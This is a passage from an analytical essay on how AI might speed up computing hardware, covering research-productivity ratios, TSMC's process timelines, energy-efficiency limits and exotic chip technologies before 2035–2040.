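In Bloom and colleagues' data, density doubled every two years while research effort grew 6% to 7% a year, which makes λ/β about 5. At that ratio, AI that permanently doubled effective research effort would eventually make chips about 32 times as dense as they would otherwise be. But TSMC plans density growth of only 7% a year. If research effort is still growing at the old rate, λ/β is close to 1, and the same doubling of effort would only double density. The case for a large effect therefore depends on whether the recent slowdown is temporary.

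Davidson's model also allows only one year between designing hardware and producing it. That is reasonable for a new chip on an existing process, but TSMC needs five to seven years for a new process and its factories. In one run of the updated model, hardware becomes about 10,000 times as efficient in the two years around full automation. Factories could not be built fast enough to deliver that gain, however good the designs were.

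Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will speed up hardware progress much, because energy efficiency is already close to the known limits of semiconductor physics. This objection is weak for the period to 2035, since Ho and colleagues' central estimate leaves room for efficiency to improve more than 100-fold at 16-bit precision. AI is more likely to help first with chip design than with manufacturing processes, because companies can test designs in simulation and release new products every year or two. If AI begins to contribute substantially in 2027, buyers could benefit from better designs before 2030, but from better processes only after about 2032.

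#### A new kind of hardware

Cotra wrote that she would bet on computation per dollar eventually exceeding her ceiling, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Of the technologies that might make this possible, she considered optical computing the nearest, with three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing further away. Several superforecasters also mentioned these technologies as reasons prices could drop suddenly.

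The record so far supports the sceptics. Most of the memory technologies Veedrac favoured failed, and manufacturers keep postponing even CFETs, which use familiar materials. A replacement for digital silicon would need its own factories and software as well as working devices, so a large effect before 2035 is very unlikely.

A small chance of a large improvement can matter, depending on what a forecast is for. A 10% chance of a tenfold improvement in computation per dollar by 2040 would hardly change the median forecast, but it would raise the mean by 90%.
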